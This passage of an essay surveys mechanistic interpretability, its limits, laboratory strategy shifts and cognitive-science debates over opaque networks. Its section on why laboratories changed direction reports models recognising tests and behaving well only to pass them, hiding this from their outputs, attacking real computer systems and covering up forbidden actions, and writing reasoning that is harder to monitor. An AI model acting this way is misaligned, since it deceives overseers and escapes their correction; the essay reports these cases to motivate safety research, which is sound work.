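These results concern the worst case, and trained networks may be easier to analyze. An NP-hardness proof typically constructs networks that encode some other difficult problem, and gradient descent may never produce anything like them. Engineers routinely solve large scheduling and chip-verification problems, even though these are also NP-hard in general. The networks people care about may have regularities that make circuits easier to find, and the weight-sparse transformers show that training can encourage such regularities.

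Adolfi and colleagues defend their approach by arguing that nobody yet knows which regularities to assume. They add that current search methods often disagree with each other or find unfaithful circuits, which suggests that the difficulty is real. This evidence is ambiguous because two methods would also disagree if a network contained several equally good circuits. The proofs are also about multi-layer perceptrons, although transformers contain these. The safest conclusion is that a quick search alone doesn't show that a circuit is the smallest one or that it is faithful on every input.

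### Checks for a claimed mechanism

Researchers can avoid many of these problems by stating what kind of claim they are making. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends that they specify the behaviour, the questions the explanation should answer, the kinds of explanation they considered and how they measured error. For causal abstraction, this includes specifying which alignment maps are allowed. Choosing easier questions won't make an explanation unique, because dropping a question never reduces the number of perfect explanations.

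When several explanations fit the results so far, researchers should report all of them and look for an intervention for which the explanations predict different outcomes. In the addition example, using 4, 5 and 6 for the second run would have been a poor choice, because the swap would give 12 whether the neurons carried $a+b$ or $b+c$.

Researchers should also repeat the search with different examples of the same behaviour. *Certified Circuits* (2026) cites evidence that one common method finds markedly different circuits when researchers only paraphrase the prompts. It proposes guarantees that the circuit will remain stable when the examples change. Other researchers use formal verification to guarantee that a given circuit stays faithful when its input changes slightly. Neither guarantee covers the problem the other addresses, and a method could still find the same misleading circuit every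 time.

Barez and colleagues describe a wider movement to make claims in the field falsifiable and reproducible. The statistical checks are practical even for large models, because many of the controls need no retraining and researchers can reuse activations already recorded. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work, which is meant to suggest hypotheses rather than test them. That exemption wouldn't cover a developer who offers a circuit as evidence that a model is safe.

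## Whether a large model can be understood as a whole

To show that a model is safe, a developer needs to know about much more than one circuit. People who predict that researchers will one day understand a large model may mean that researchers will be able to describe most of its parts, that these descriptions will together explain what the model does, or that they will rule out dangerous behaviour nobody has yet seen.

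### From describing parts to ruling things out

The first claim, that people can describe most parts, already has decent support for neurons. AI agents' descriptions of neurons in one Qwen model captured about three-quarters of what the rest of the model used from each neuron's strong activations.

To explain a model's behaviour, researchers also need to know how its parts work together, and small errors in describing the parts add up. Suppose an answer depends on ten successive steps, and the description of each step is right for 90 per cent of prompts. If the errors are independent, all ten descriptions are right for only about 35 per cent of prompts. If each description is right for 99 per cent of prompts, all ten are right for about 90 per cent.

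Ruling out a behaviour is harder still. A model might add a security flaw to code only when the prompt mentions a certain company. Researchers could perfectly explain its answers to a million other prompts without discovering this. To rule it out, they would have to show that nothing in the network, including the parts they haven't described, produces the behaviour on any input.

Testing the model's behaviour can't settle this either. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) acknowledges that nobody can test a model in every possible environment, so the company relies on tests in more limited settings. If a million randomly chosen prompts produce no bad answers, we can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below about 3 in a million. A service that answers a billion similar prompts a day could still give about 3,000 bad answers in that time.

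That calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. OpenAI reports that more capable models are better at spotting signs that a situation is artificial. In one comparison, models that often reasoned about a test's purpose respected warnings more often in real use than in similar tests, so a test can also make a model look worse than it is.

### Three premises for optimism

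The optimistic argument starts from the premise that larger models have narrower parts, as Cammarata found in his image classifiers. *I Can See Everything*, from the newsletter thezvi, quotes his claim that people can now understand most neurons "in models up to trillions of parameters". Eric Ho makes a similar point about structure in Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability*. His company could recover a species' place on the tree of life from the activations of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes. Narrow parts are easier to describe, but there are also more of them, so this premise supports the first claim more than the other two.

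The second premise is that explaining one part of a network limits what the neighbouring parts could be doing, as in Cammarata's comparison with a crossword. Suppose ten neurons form a chain and each has three plausible descriptions, which gives 59,049 combinations. If each description of one neuron fits only one description of the next, three combinations remain, and an experiment on any one neuron could show which is correct. But this works only where the connections are few and strong. If a neuron receives a little from each of several thousand others, knowing what one of them does hardly narrows down what the receiving neuron does. Mistakes can also spread, as they do in a crossword when a wrong answer happens to fit.

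The third premise is that AI agents can do the work. Ho guessed that the world had fewer than 150 full-time interpretability researchers. If they spent an hour on each of the 442,368 MLP neurons in Qwen3-8B, they would finish in about a year and a half. Spending an hour on each of the 98 billion pairs of these neurons would take nearly 50 million person-years, and a million AI agents working day and night would need 11 years. Agents can therefore describe every neuron, but they can't study every combination, so the second premise must also hold for them to be able to tell which combinations to skip.

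Someone also has to check the agents' work. A developer who relies on one AI's assessment that another is safe still needs a reason to trust the first one.

### Leo Gao's case for the ambitious goal

Leo Gao, first author on OpenAI's study of weight-sparse transformers, argues that researchers should still aim to understand networks fully, though he admits this might not be possible.

His first reason is that we often can't tell from outward behaviour which of two hypotheses is right, such as whether a model is honest or only pretending to be. He compares this to fixing a program. A programmer can add lines that print a few values and slowly piece together a confusing picture, but with a debugger, which shows the program's internal state, they may see at once that several assumptions were wrong.

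Gao's other reason is that future AI systems will probably look very different from today's. People who know why a safety method works have a better chance of making it work on a new system, or at least of noticing when it is about to fail, than people who found it by trial and error.

Gao also thinks the field has made progress. The GPT-2 circuit for choosing a name has 1,664 attention channels, 64 in each of its 26 heads. In his team's sparse models, about half a dozen channels and neurons explain behaviour of roughly similar complexity. He recognises that the comparison is somewhat unfair, because his team trained new models to be easy to read. He hopes the next step will be an interpretable equivalent of GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model, and that patterns found there will help researchers build an interpretable GPT-2.

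Every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests Gao knows of. He considers this useful because it leaves the field much room to improve, and researchers can measure progress by adopting stricter tests over time. The zero scores also show that researchers are far from being able to rule anything out.

One critic asked Gao what full understanding would mean. Nobody could keep every detail of a large model in their head. A person might look up the details a question requires, but they would still have to show that nothing elsewhere in the model changes the answer. Gao could settle for well-supported answers, but his programme would then start to look like the less ambitious ones. This is a fair criticism of the word "full", but Gao's two reasons don't depend on it; a debugger that shows most of a program's state is still much better than a few printed values.

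### A library and its catalogue

In May 2025, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued in AI Frontiers that researchers want a description of a huge model to be both very detailed and short enough to grasp. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes. Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that anyone could reduce the model's behaviour to a kilobyte, or about a paragraph, which is a billion times smaller. If someone could, they add, the model probably didn't need to be so big.

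A large model probably can't be described in a paragraph, but a longer description can still be useful. Suppose, for illustration, that each parameter in an 8-billion-parameter model holds 4 bits of learned information. The total is 32 billion bits, or 4 gigabytes. A long novel is about a megabyte of plain text, so a complete description would be as long as 4,000 novels.

A complete description of a large model could be useful even if nobody read all of it, just as a library is. Someone who wanted to know how the model adds two numbers would need to read only a small part, provided the description was well organized and indexed. One part of a model may belong under several headings, like the addition feature in Claude that also helps predict the year of a journal, but the index can handle that with cross-references.

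This is a good reply if the reader has a specific question. It is less helpful to an inspector who wants to be sure that none of the 4,000 books contains a dangerous instruction, because one may be filed under a heading the inspector never thought to check.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue more broadly that a language model is a complex system, in which many weak connections produce behaviour that no single part shows. Psychologists don't explain a person's behaviour neuron by neuron, and a driver often can't say why they chose one parking space over the one next to it. Models also tend to behave much the same after researchers remove whole layers, which Hendrycks and Hiscott take as a sign that researchers can learn less from individual components than from how they are organised.

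Christopher Potts, a researcher at Stanford, answered this kind of scepticism three months later in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025). He argues that networks are closed, deterministic systems that people designed and built, so they ought to be easier to understand than living things, and biologists don't seem discouraged from studying those. The appeal to design doesn't help his argument much, since people designed only the training procedure.

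Goodfire makes a better version of the argument, based on access. Biologists work with imperfect and indirect measurements, whereas researchers can record any activation in a network and repeat any experiment. Researchers can also run a model on the same input a thousand times and alter one neuron each time, which nobody can do with a human brain. Still, biology is a modest precedent. Biologists understand a great deal about cells, but drug companies have to run trials because nobody can rule out side effects from that knowledge alone.

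### Exceptions, leftovers and combinations

Even an orderly description may leave out the cases that matter most. Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that much of a model's complexity exists to handle situations that no simple rule covers, and that these are often the dangerous ones. They cite a 2023 study in which DeepMind researchers spent months finding the components that Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, used for one task. When the task's format changed slightly, those components worked less well, so other parts of the model must also have been involved.

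They also cite a 2021 study of the language model BERT. The sentences that most strongly activated one neuron seemed to share a clear theme, but the theme disappeared when the researchers used a different collection of text. In both studies, researchers found the problem by testing their explanation on new material. That is encouraging, but researchers can only find exceptions this way if they think to test for them.

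Some parts also have no explanation yet. Cammarata estimates these at 2 to 4 per cent of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B. The same share of the 442,368 neurons in the smaller Qwen3-8B would be roughly 9,000 to 18,000, though the real number could be quite different because his estimate is for another model and counts poles rather than neurons. Chris Olah has suggested that the unexplained part could be far larger. *The Beauty of Something Grown* quotes his remark that much of what networks contain may be "effectively unobservable dark matter".

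A small share of unexplained neurons could include a whole complicated mechanism, because those neurons may well not be scattered at random. A neuron may be hard to describe *because* it does something unfamiliar, in which case the neurons of an unfamiliar mechanism would tend to go unexplained together. An optimist could dismiss this possibility if the unexplained neurons were scattered at random. If they made up 3 per cent of the total, the chance that they included all ten neurons of a mechanism would then be less than one in a million billion.

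Even good descriptions of every neuron would not resolve Nanda's worry about neurons that do harm only in combination. The usual answer is that most pairs of neurons barely interact. If each neuron in Qwen3-8B interacted strongly with only 100 others, there would be about 22 million pairs to check instead of 98 billion, a realistic job for AI agents. But nobody has shown that interactions in large models are this sparse. Checking pairs might also miss a harmful combination of three or four neurons.

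Models also keep changing, so the developer may replace a model before a months-long analysis of it is finished. Gao would answer that lessons from one model carry over to the next, and faster AI agents would also help. But some changes affect what researchers are trying to study. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. An account of how an older model used its written reasoning may not apply to it.

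### Why the laboratories changed direction

In December 2025, Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had stopped trying to reverse-engineer networks completely and now worked on practical safety problems. It measures progress with "proxy tasks", which are tests with a clear result, chosen so that success would be real evidence that the larger goal is closer.

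Its main example is Anthropic's pre-release testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to zero. The model had become good at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. Jack Lindsey's team found a direction in the model's activations that represented its awareness of being tested. When they subtracted this direction, misaligned behaviour appeared at a rate of about 8 per cent. They didn't need to know how the model recognised a test to do this.

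Potts had been looking for an example like this. He had answers to most sceptics. To those who thought interpretability had never improved a model, he cited the discovery of induction heads, which are attention heads that continue repeated patterns. That discovery led to better versions of the state-space model, a rival to the transformer. But he conceded that he had no success story about safety. In 2025, an update made GPT-4o extremely sycophantic. People noticed this from the model's behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the training and the system prompt. As far as the public knows, nobody found a circuit for the sycophancy.

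The Sonnet 4.5 audit largely answers his complaint, and others have followed. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. A tool that turned activations into sentences revealed cases in which the model's activations represented the situation as a test, but its output didn't mention this. In a separate exercise, AI agents with the tool did better than those without it at investigating a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned.

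Anthropic's interpretability team announced its own change of direction on 3 December 2026. Lindsey writes that the team had mainly tried to understand networks fully, by splitting them into readable components and describing how the components interact. It now focuses on research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on studying models at other levels of abstraction.

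He gives several reasons. Developers increasingly need interpretability to catch misbehaviour during training and use, because reading what a model writes may become less reliable. Besides the result for Mythos 5.2, he cites OpenAI's report that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude and other models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it did so, and its activations are an obvious place to look.

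In their November 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues compare the aims, assumptions and trade-offs of six orientations, including the pragmatic and the ambitious, rather than treating this as a choice between two camps. The other four involve studying how models learn, tracing the causes of behaviour over time, having models interpret themselves, and automating the research. Barez and colleagues also warn that a partial or mistaken understanding can create false confidence, a risk for all six.

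### Impossible, or too slow

Lindsey's reasons are mostly about urgency, and would be good ones even if full understanding were certain to arrive in ten years. A company that has to explain an incident this month can only use the methods it has. The team's interest in other levels of abstraction may also reflect a judgement that a list of components isn't always the most useful way to understand a model, but that doesn't imply that the old goal is impossible.

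DeepMind's decision had more to do with results. Its researchers thought they had learned little from much of their work on sparse autoencoders, and near-complete reverse-engineering still felt "far out of reach" to them. But they wrote that they couldn't rule out success with enough time and investment.

Nanda has been blunter in an interview. Wiblin's introduction to it summarises his view as the most ambitious vision for the field being "probably dead". *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds* quotes Nanda as saying that he sees no "realistic world" in which people understand enough to give robust guarantees. Someone could share this pessimism about ruling things out and still expect researchers to describe most neurons and explain a good deal of behaviour.

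The field's disappointments are better evidence against particular methods than against the goal. According to *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, researchers gave up hope of "One True Technique" after different teams mapped the same AI and got different results. Hendrycks and Hiscott went further, describing the returns on interpretability as roughly nonexistent and recommending that everyone plan on the assumption that the mechanistic approach won't work. This was defensible advice on spending in May 2025, but it was weaker as a prediction because so few people had worked on the problem. The audits since then have also produced real returns, though mostly from the top-down methods that Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer.

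Some critics think the pragmatic turn has its own drawback. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that interpretability methods take extra work and must compete with simpler methods that don't, so research survives by outperforming those methods, whether or not it improves anyone's understanding. A commenter on DeepMind's post made a similar point, that Newton and Darwin could hardly have said in advance what their theories would be useful for. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from modest improvements.

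Both may be right, since a field can do some of each. But if most researchers now follow the large laboratories, slow progress towards full understanding over the next few years will be hard to interpret, because few people will have been working on it.

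## How cognitive science responds to systems it cannot read

In the 1980s, cognitive scientists, who study the mind using psychology, linguistics and computer science, encountered neural networks they couldn't interpret. Connectionists had begun to model reading, grammar and memory with small networks. The networks made some of the same mistakes as people, and their builders often couldn't explain why. Some cognitive scientists deny that such networks explain anything. Others experiment on them as they would on animals, and still others think the networks' success should change theories of how the mind is built.

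### Prediction without a theory

Michael McCloskey argued in *Networks and Theories* (1991) that a connectionist network is neither a theory of cognition nor a simulation of one. Suppose a network learns to read English words aloud and, like many people, has more trouble with "yacht" than with "boat". A psychologist who wants to know why people find "yacht" harder now has two systems to explain instead of one. McCloskey still thought that networks could help people develop theories, much as animal models help medical researchers.

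Mark Seidenberg, who had built a reading network of this kind, replied in 1993 with a distinction borrowed from Noam Chomsky. As Goldsmith (1998) recounts, Seidenberg separated descriptive theories, which organise experimental findings, from explanatory ones, which derive the findings from more general principles. For a network, those principles could be its architecture, learning rule and training data. The trouble with "yacht" might then come from its rare spelling, and a psychologist could check this by changing the training words, without reading the weights. This reply is good for a small network but much weaker for a language model, because nobody can retrain one from scratch to test each guess about its data.

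The dispute returned in July 2025, when Nature published *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* by Binz, Akata and colleagues. They had rewritten 160 psychological experiments as text, including 10.7 million choices by about 60,000 people. In some of these experiments, people choose repeatedly between two slot machines and learn which pays better. The researchers fine-tuned the open model Llama 3.1 70B to predict each person's next choice, and called the result Centaur. Fine-tuning left the original parameters unchanged and adjusted only a small added set, equal to 0.15 per cent of the total.

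The researchers tested Centaur on people whose choices it had not seen. Averaged on a logarithmic scale, it gave their actual choices a probability of about 64 per cent, compared with about 57 per cent for models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks and about 56 per cent for Llama without fine-tuning. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one of the experiments compared. It also beat them when the researchers changed a task's cover story from spaceships to magic carpets, and when they added a third slot machine. It predicted choices better than Llama on logical reasoning, which the researchers had deliberately left out of the training data.

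Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues replied in *Centaur: A model without a theory* (2025) that nobody had tested Centaur severely, and that the basic limits of human cognition don't constrain it. According to Kritik Bakis' *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind*, the team found that Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, whereas people usually recall about seven. In a reaction-time test, they could make it respond in one millisecond. Bowers compared Centaur and the mind to a digital and an analogue clock, which can show the same time while working differently.

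The digit test is the most useful of these objections because it points to a difference in mechanism. A transformer can attend directly to any earlier position in its text, so there is no particular reason to expect it to lose the eighth digit. Williams and colleagues recommend studying unusual cases and patterns of breakdown because they can point to such differences, and think it is misleading to treat research on behaviour and research on mechanisms as opposed.

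Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, object that Centaur rules out too little. No serious theory of memory allows memories to become easier to recall as time passes, but someone could train a Centaur on invented data in which they do. Binz and colleagues had found that Centaur, like the people in an earlier study, predicted human players' moves in economic games much better than an artificial player's (64 per cent against 35). This shows that the finished model has human biases, but it doesn't answer the objection that the same method would fit other data just as well.

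Orr and colleagues also calculate that the model has 7,000 parameters for every choice in its data. This figure overstates the overfitting problem, since fine-tuning adjusted only about ten parameters per choice and the tests used new people and tasks. Their better objection is that many participants originally saw pictures or worked under time pressure, while Centaur read a description. Nobody has given people the text version to see whether they would choose the same way.

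Centaur may also predict choices for the wrong reasons. *New study challenges claim that AI can think like a human*, from The Brighter Side of News, reports on researchers who suspect that it relies on statistical shortcuts. If people tend to repeat their last choice, for example, a model given that choice can predict the next one without using the instructions. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) therefore calls for a careful examination of the training data. Binz and colleagues had partly anticipated this worry. In three kinds of experiment, they ran Centaur with only its own earlier choices to go on. In a slot-machine task, it scored about as well as people and explored the machines in a similar way.

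These objections show that Centaur isn't a theory of the mind, and the published paper doesn't quite claim that it is. Orr and colleagues note that the preprint had called it the first true unified model of human cognition. The Nature version says that such models can guide theories, which seems right. If Centaur predicts a choice well and an existing theory predicts it badly, the choice wasn't random, so the theory has missed something that a psychologist still has to identify. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding* gives Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley's equations as an example of a model that both predicts and explains. They predict the shape of the nerve impulse and attribute it to sodium moving quickly into the cell and potassium moving slowly out.

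### Donkey Kong under the microscope

Researchers can experiment on a neural network they cannot read, much as they would on a laboratory animal. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) asked whether the usual experiments of neuroscience lead to understanding when applied to a system that engineers already understand. They studied the MOS 6502, a chip used in early home computers and video games. Enthusiasts had photographed its circuits and built an exact simulation of its 3,510 main transistors. Jonas and Kording used the simulation to start up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and treated each game as a behaviour of the chip.

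An engineering student can explain how such a chip works. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, sends numbers from small stores called registers to a unit that does arithmetic, and saves the result. The arithmetic unit contains adders made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to see how much of this explanation the methods would recover.

The first experiment in "Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" damaged a chip's transistors one at a time, as neuroscientists study brain injuries, and checked whether each of three video games could still draw its first picture. Damaging any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, damaging any one of another 1,565 made no difference, and damaging any one of 186 stopped exactly one game. It would be a mistake to conclude that those 186 are specialized for particular games, because they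 perform simple steps, such as part of an addition, that one game needed at the start and the others didn't.

The other methods had similar problems:

| Method | What it found | What an engineer knows |
|---|---|---|
| Sort transistors by their connections | Several "types", some of which store information | All the transistors are physically of one type |
| Compare each transistor's activity with the screen | A few that seem tuned to the brightness of the latest pixel | The examples have no direct connection with brightness |
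| Average the activity in each region | Rhythms like those in brain recordings | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Use one region's past activity to predict another's | In one game, no influence of the accumulator (which holds results) on the registers | The accumulator does influence the registers |
| Compress all the activity into six patterns | Patterns that follow the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing | Both signals are real, but they reveal little about how the chip computes |

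Jonas and Kording had the same access to their chip that researchers have to a neural network, and they concluded that even unlimited data is not enough to produce understanding. Goodfire's point that a network is easier to access and study than a brain therefore can't fully answer this warning.

How researchers use that access matters more. Jonas and Kording thought their damage experiments would have meant more if they had controlled the code the chip was running, because starting a video game involves many computations at once. Interpretability researchers can isolate a computation by comparing prompts that differ by a single word. With patching, they can also test predictions much more specific than whether a game will crash.

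A specific prediction requires a hypothesis, however. Jonas and Kording say they could have searched for adders if they had known the chip contained any, and researchers found the rotations in modular addition because they already knew about waves. The warning therefore applies almost fully to exploratory work on language models. Naming a neuron after the texts that activate it is much like matching transistors to pixels. A component named after the one task on which it proved necessary may be no more specific to that task than the chip's "Donkey Kong transistors" were to that game. Jonas and Kording advise trying methods first on systems whose workings are already clear, which interpretability researchers can do by building small networks with a known mechanism.

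Anthropic's researchers have embraced the comparison with living things. "This is very much a biological type of analysis," Josh Batson told MIT Technology Review, as Futurism reports, adding that it isn't like mathematics or physics. His colleagues' study of Claude's circuits has "biology" in its title. The comparison describes their practice well, since they trace one mechanism at a time and expect exceptions. Futurism also compares the work to MRI scans of the brain, but this is less apt because a scanner averages over very many neurons.

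### Thoughts that come in pairs

At their most ambitious, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism*, connectionists wanted to replace the formal rules and sentence-like representations of earlier theories of mind. Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), argued that this could not work. Their argument from systematicity runs roughly as follows:

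1. Anyone who can think "John loves Mary" can also think "Mary loves John", and the same holds for thoughts in general.
2. This is no accident, so a theory of the mind has to explain it.
3. A symbol system explains it, because the two thoughts have the same parts in a different arrangement, and its rules apply to either arrangement.
4. Being a neural network doesn't explain it, because someone could just as well build a network that represents only one of the two thoughts.
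5. A network could implement a symbol system, but then the symbols would explain the thinking and the network would be only the hardware.

Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, describe two common replies to Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument: that specialised networks can be more systematic than the two allowed, and that people are less systematic than they supposed.

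In Paul Smolensky's 1988 account, a network satisfies many soft numerical constraints at once, and the result can roughly resemble obedience to hard rules. The rules describe what the system is competent to do, but its behaviour will usually depart from them somewhat. This account rejects the choice between a network that has no symbols and one that merely implements them.

He also proposed a way for lists of numbers to hold structure. Let John be (1, 2) and Mary be (3, 1). Adding the two gives (4, 3) whoever loves whom, so addition alone loses the difference. Smolensky therefore gave each role a list of numbers too, say (1, 0) for the lover and (0, 1) for the loved one. Multiplying every number for a person by every number for their role gives a small table, and the sum of the tables represents the whole thought (leaving out the verb):

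$$\text{John loves Mary}=\begin{pmatrix}1&3\\2&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \text{Mary loves John}=\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}$$

The lover is in the first column and the loved one in the second. A network that builds its representations this way can represent the second thought as soon as it can represent the first. Fodor and Brian McLaughlin objected in 1990 that the parts of such a sum aren't present in it the way words are present in a sentence, so they can't cause anything.

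### Symbolic behaviour without symbolic design

For many years the experiments favoured Fodor and Pylyshyn, because even networks trained on perfectly systematic data often failed on new combinations. In 2023 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni reported in Nature a training method that addressed this failure. They trained a small transformer on a long series of miniature languages. In one of them, "dax" might mean a red circle and "fep" might mean "three times", so the right response to "dax fep" is three red circles. The meanings changed from one language to the next, so memorising them was useless, and the training instead gave the network practice at combining newly introduced words. It then did about as well as people on new languages of this kind and made some of the same errors.

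Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted an explanation of why a mind *must* be systematic, and this result does not provide one. The network behaved systematically because of its training, not its architecture, and different training would have made it less systematic. Someone who thinks that people also learn to be systematic can still accept training as the explanation.

*Whither symbols*, by Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, extends the argument to large language models. People combine ideas freely, produce new sentences and learn from few examples, and psychologists had inferred from this that people think in symbols. Griffiths and colleagues argue that networks now do all three well enough to undermine the inference. In one study, about 67 per cent of the sentences that GPT-2 wrote had a grammatical structure that no sentence in its training data shared. Where networks fail, people sometimes fail similarly,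 as when general knowledge interferes with judgements of logical validity.

They still see a use for symbols in describing the problem that both people and networks solve, because the networks learned from language, mathematics and computer code, which are all symbolic. In Marr's terms, symbols belong at the top level, but the old evidence no longer establishes that they belong at the middle level, which describes how the problem is solved.

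Griffiths and colleagues acknowledge that language models learn from far more data than people do, which weakens the comparison between them. A child hears perhaps 10 to 100 million words, while a large model is trained on trillions, and models trained on a child's share are much less impressive. Also, if language models turned out to contain symbols of their own, their behaviour would no longer show that a system can do without them.

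### Editing a word's role

Researchers have found several mechanisms that look symbolic. Griffiths and colleagues cite "function vectors", which are extracted from a few examples of a task, such as giving opposites. When researchers add the vector to the model's activations on another prompt, the model gives opposites there too, even though that prompt contains no examples. This resembles a symbolic operation because it applies to whatever word comes next. But the circuit GPT-2 uses to pick a name breaks after small grammatical changes that a person would hardly notice.

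The most extensive test is McCoy, Soulos and colleagues' *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026), which Smolensky co-wrote. They asked whether ordinary networks arrive at his scheme without anyone designing it in. For each input, they listed the items and their roles, and fitted a formula to the network's activations:

$$E=W\Big(\sum_i f_i\otimes r_i\Big)+b$$

Here $f_i$ and $r_i$ are the lists of numbers for an item and its role, $\otimes$ multiplies the two lists to produce a table, and $W$ and $b$ stretch and shift the sum to fit the network's coordinates. The formula's output then replaces the real activations, and the network finishes its computation from there.

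Researchers tested a formula that assigns roles to items in the input, using GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI. At every layer, they replaced the activations for the whole variable part of the input with ones computed from the formula. The model did almost as well as before on six tasks in arithmetic, logic, programming and grammar. The largest loss, in arithmetic, was 2.4 percentage points. A version of the formula that gave every item the same role did worse on all six tasks.

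They also edited single parts of the sum. In "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they subtracted "polite" as a description of the object and added it as a description of the subject. The model's output then changed as if the input had been "The polite economists stopped the tourists". Across 31 kinds of edit, the output changed as intended about 90 per cent of the time. This is a fairly direct answer to Fodor and McLaughlin, because changing one part of the sum has the same effect as changing that part of the sentence.

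When McCoy and colleagues left certain pairings of word and role out of the examples used to fit the formula, it still predicted the activations for those pairings well in most of the networks, so it hadn't simply recorded every pairing. They also fitted the formula to the activations rather than to the right answers, and it is much more restricted than the alignment maps that can match any algorithm to a random network.

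But they chose tasks with an obvious structure and supplied the roles themselves, using a separate set for each task. The method doesn't show how the model builds these representations or what later layers do with them. It may also make a network appear to have more structure than it does, since a formula with richer roles can imitate a network with simpler ones.

Cognitive scientists disagree about whether such a network *has* symbols. Eliminativists hold that the success of networks lets psychologists drop symbols from their theories, while implementationalists, such as Fodor and Pylyshyn, hold that any successful network must contain a symbol system. McCoy and colleagues defend Smolensky's intermediate view that networks approach symbol systems without quite becoming them. They call this view limitivism. They cite the edits that failed, but this evidence is weak because an edit can also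 fail when the researchers' formula is slightly wrong.

Their better evidence comes from a second network that they trained to reconstruct a sentence from a language model's activations at the full stop. Given activations from a middle layer of GPT-OSS, it reconstructed 71 per cent of complex sentences exactly. Given the cleaner activations produced by the formula, it reconstructed 96 per cent, although it had never trained on them. They infer that the model contains a noisy copy of a symbolic structure. This is plausible, but the comparison unfairly favours the formula, which started from a complete list of the words, some of which the model may have lost.

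In a 2020 study, networks trained on sentences where "hedgehog" appeared only as the subject often made errors when it was the object. Fodor and Pylyshyn thought that people's abilities don't have gaps of this kind. McCoy and colleagues suggest that a network may develop structured representations only for combinations that appeared in its training data.

### What a look inside could decide

McCloskey's objection holds only while nobody can read the network. If researchers traced the steps by which Centaur chooses a slot machine, they would have a theory of Centaur and a new hypothesis about people, which they would still need to test against people's errors, reaction times and brain recordings. Binz and colleagues found that fine-tuning Centaur on human choices brought its activations closer to human brain activity, but the two can be similar without sharing a mechanism.

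Inspection can also decide between claims about symbols in a particular network. If editing the network's representation of a word's role reliably changes the output, that is evidence against the view that the network has nothing like symbols. Errors that follow from the soft constraints Smolensky described are evidence against the view that it runs an exact symbol system.

Neither result would carry over directly to people, because the networks learned from text written by people who already use symbols, and from far more of it than any child encounters. A better test would look inside a network trained on the kind of experience a child has, with little code or formal mathematics. Griffiths and colleagues report that such networks don't yet have strong symbolic abilities, so there may be little to find. If a later network acquired these abilities and contained roles and fillers, it would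 show that a mind can come to use symbols without being born with them, but not that human minds do so.

Experiments alone cannot settle how exact a match has to be. If nine in ten edits work, an eliminativist can call the symbols a convenient approximation, and an implementationalist can attribute the failures to noise. Researchers could test whether the failures are random or serve some purpose, such as handling parts of language that follow no clear rule. They would still have to agree on when one system counts as implementing another, which Griffiths and colleagues regard as partly a philosophical question.

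## What opaque networks mean for theories of mind

Some philosophers have used unreadable networks to argue against the existence of beliefs, a more drastic conclusion than that the mind has no symbols. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) argued in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* that if human memory is a network of a certain kind, there are no beliefs. *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* calls this the most widely debated argument from connectionism to eliminativism, the view that beliefs and desires don't exist.

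### An argument against beliefs

The argument has four premises:

1. Common sense treats beliefs as separate states, each with its own content, that can cause actions and further beliefs. A person can gain or lose one belief and keep all the others.
2. In some networks, no separate part or state carries any single piece of information.
3. If human memory is such a network, nothing in it fits the common-sense description of a belief.
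4. If a better theory contains nothing like the things an older theory described, those things never existed. Chemists concluded this about phlogiston, the substance that burning objects supposedly released.

It follows that if human memory is such a network, there are no beliefs. Ramsey and colleagues defended only this conditional claim and thought it was too early to tell whether memory works that way.

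They illustrate the first premise with Inspector Clouseau, who hears a butler claim that he stayed at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes the hotel is closed for the season and the train no longer runs. Either belief could lead him to conclude that the butler is lying. On the common-sense view, there is a fact about whether he used one belief, the other, or both.

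To illustrate the second premise, Ramsey and colleagues trained a network with four hidden neurons to classify 16 sentences, such as "Dogs have fur" and "Fish have legs", as true or false. Many of its weights contributed to every answer, and each weight helped with many sentences. They then trained another network on the same sentences plus "Fish have eggs". The two networks' weights differed in many places, and no particular part of the second network stored the extra sentence. They concluded that it makes no sense to ask whether the stored information that dogs have fur played a part in a particular answer.

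Some critics reject the first premise. They hold that saying Clouseau thinks the hotel is closed makes no claim about how his brain stores this. The fourth premise is also doubtful, because a theory can be badly wrong about things that do exist. Copernicus showed that Ptolemy had misdescribed the planets, but the planets are real. Ramsey and colleagues admit that no general rule separates such cases from those like phlogiston, where the thing described doesn't exist, so deciding is a judgement call.

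### How a language model stores a fact

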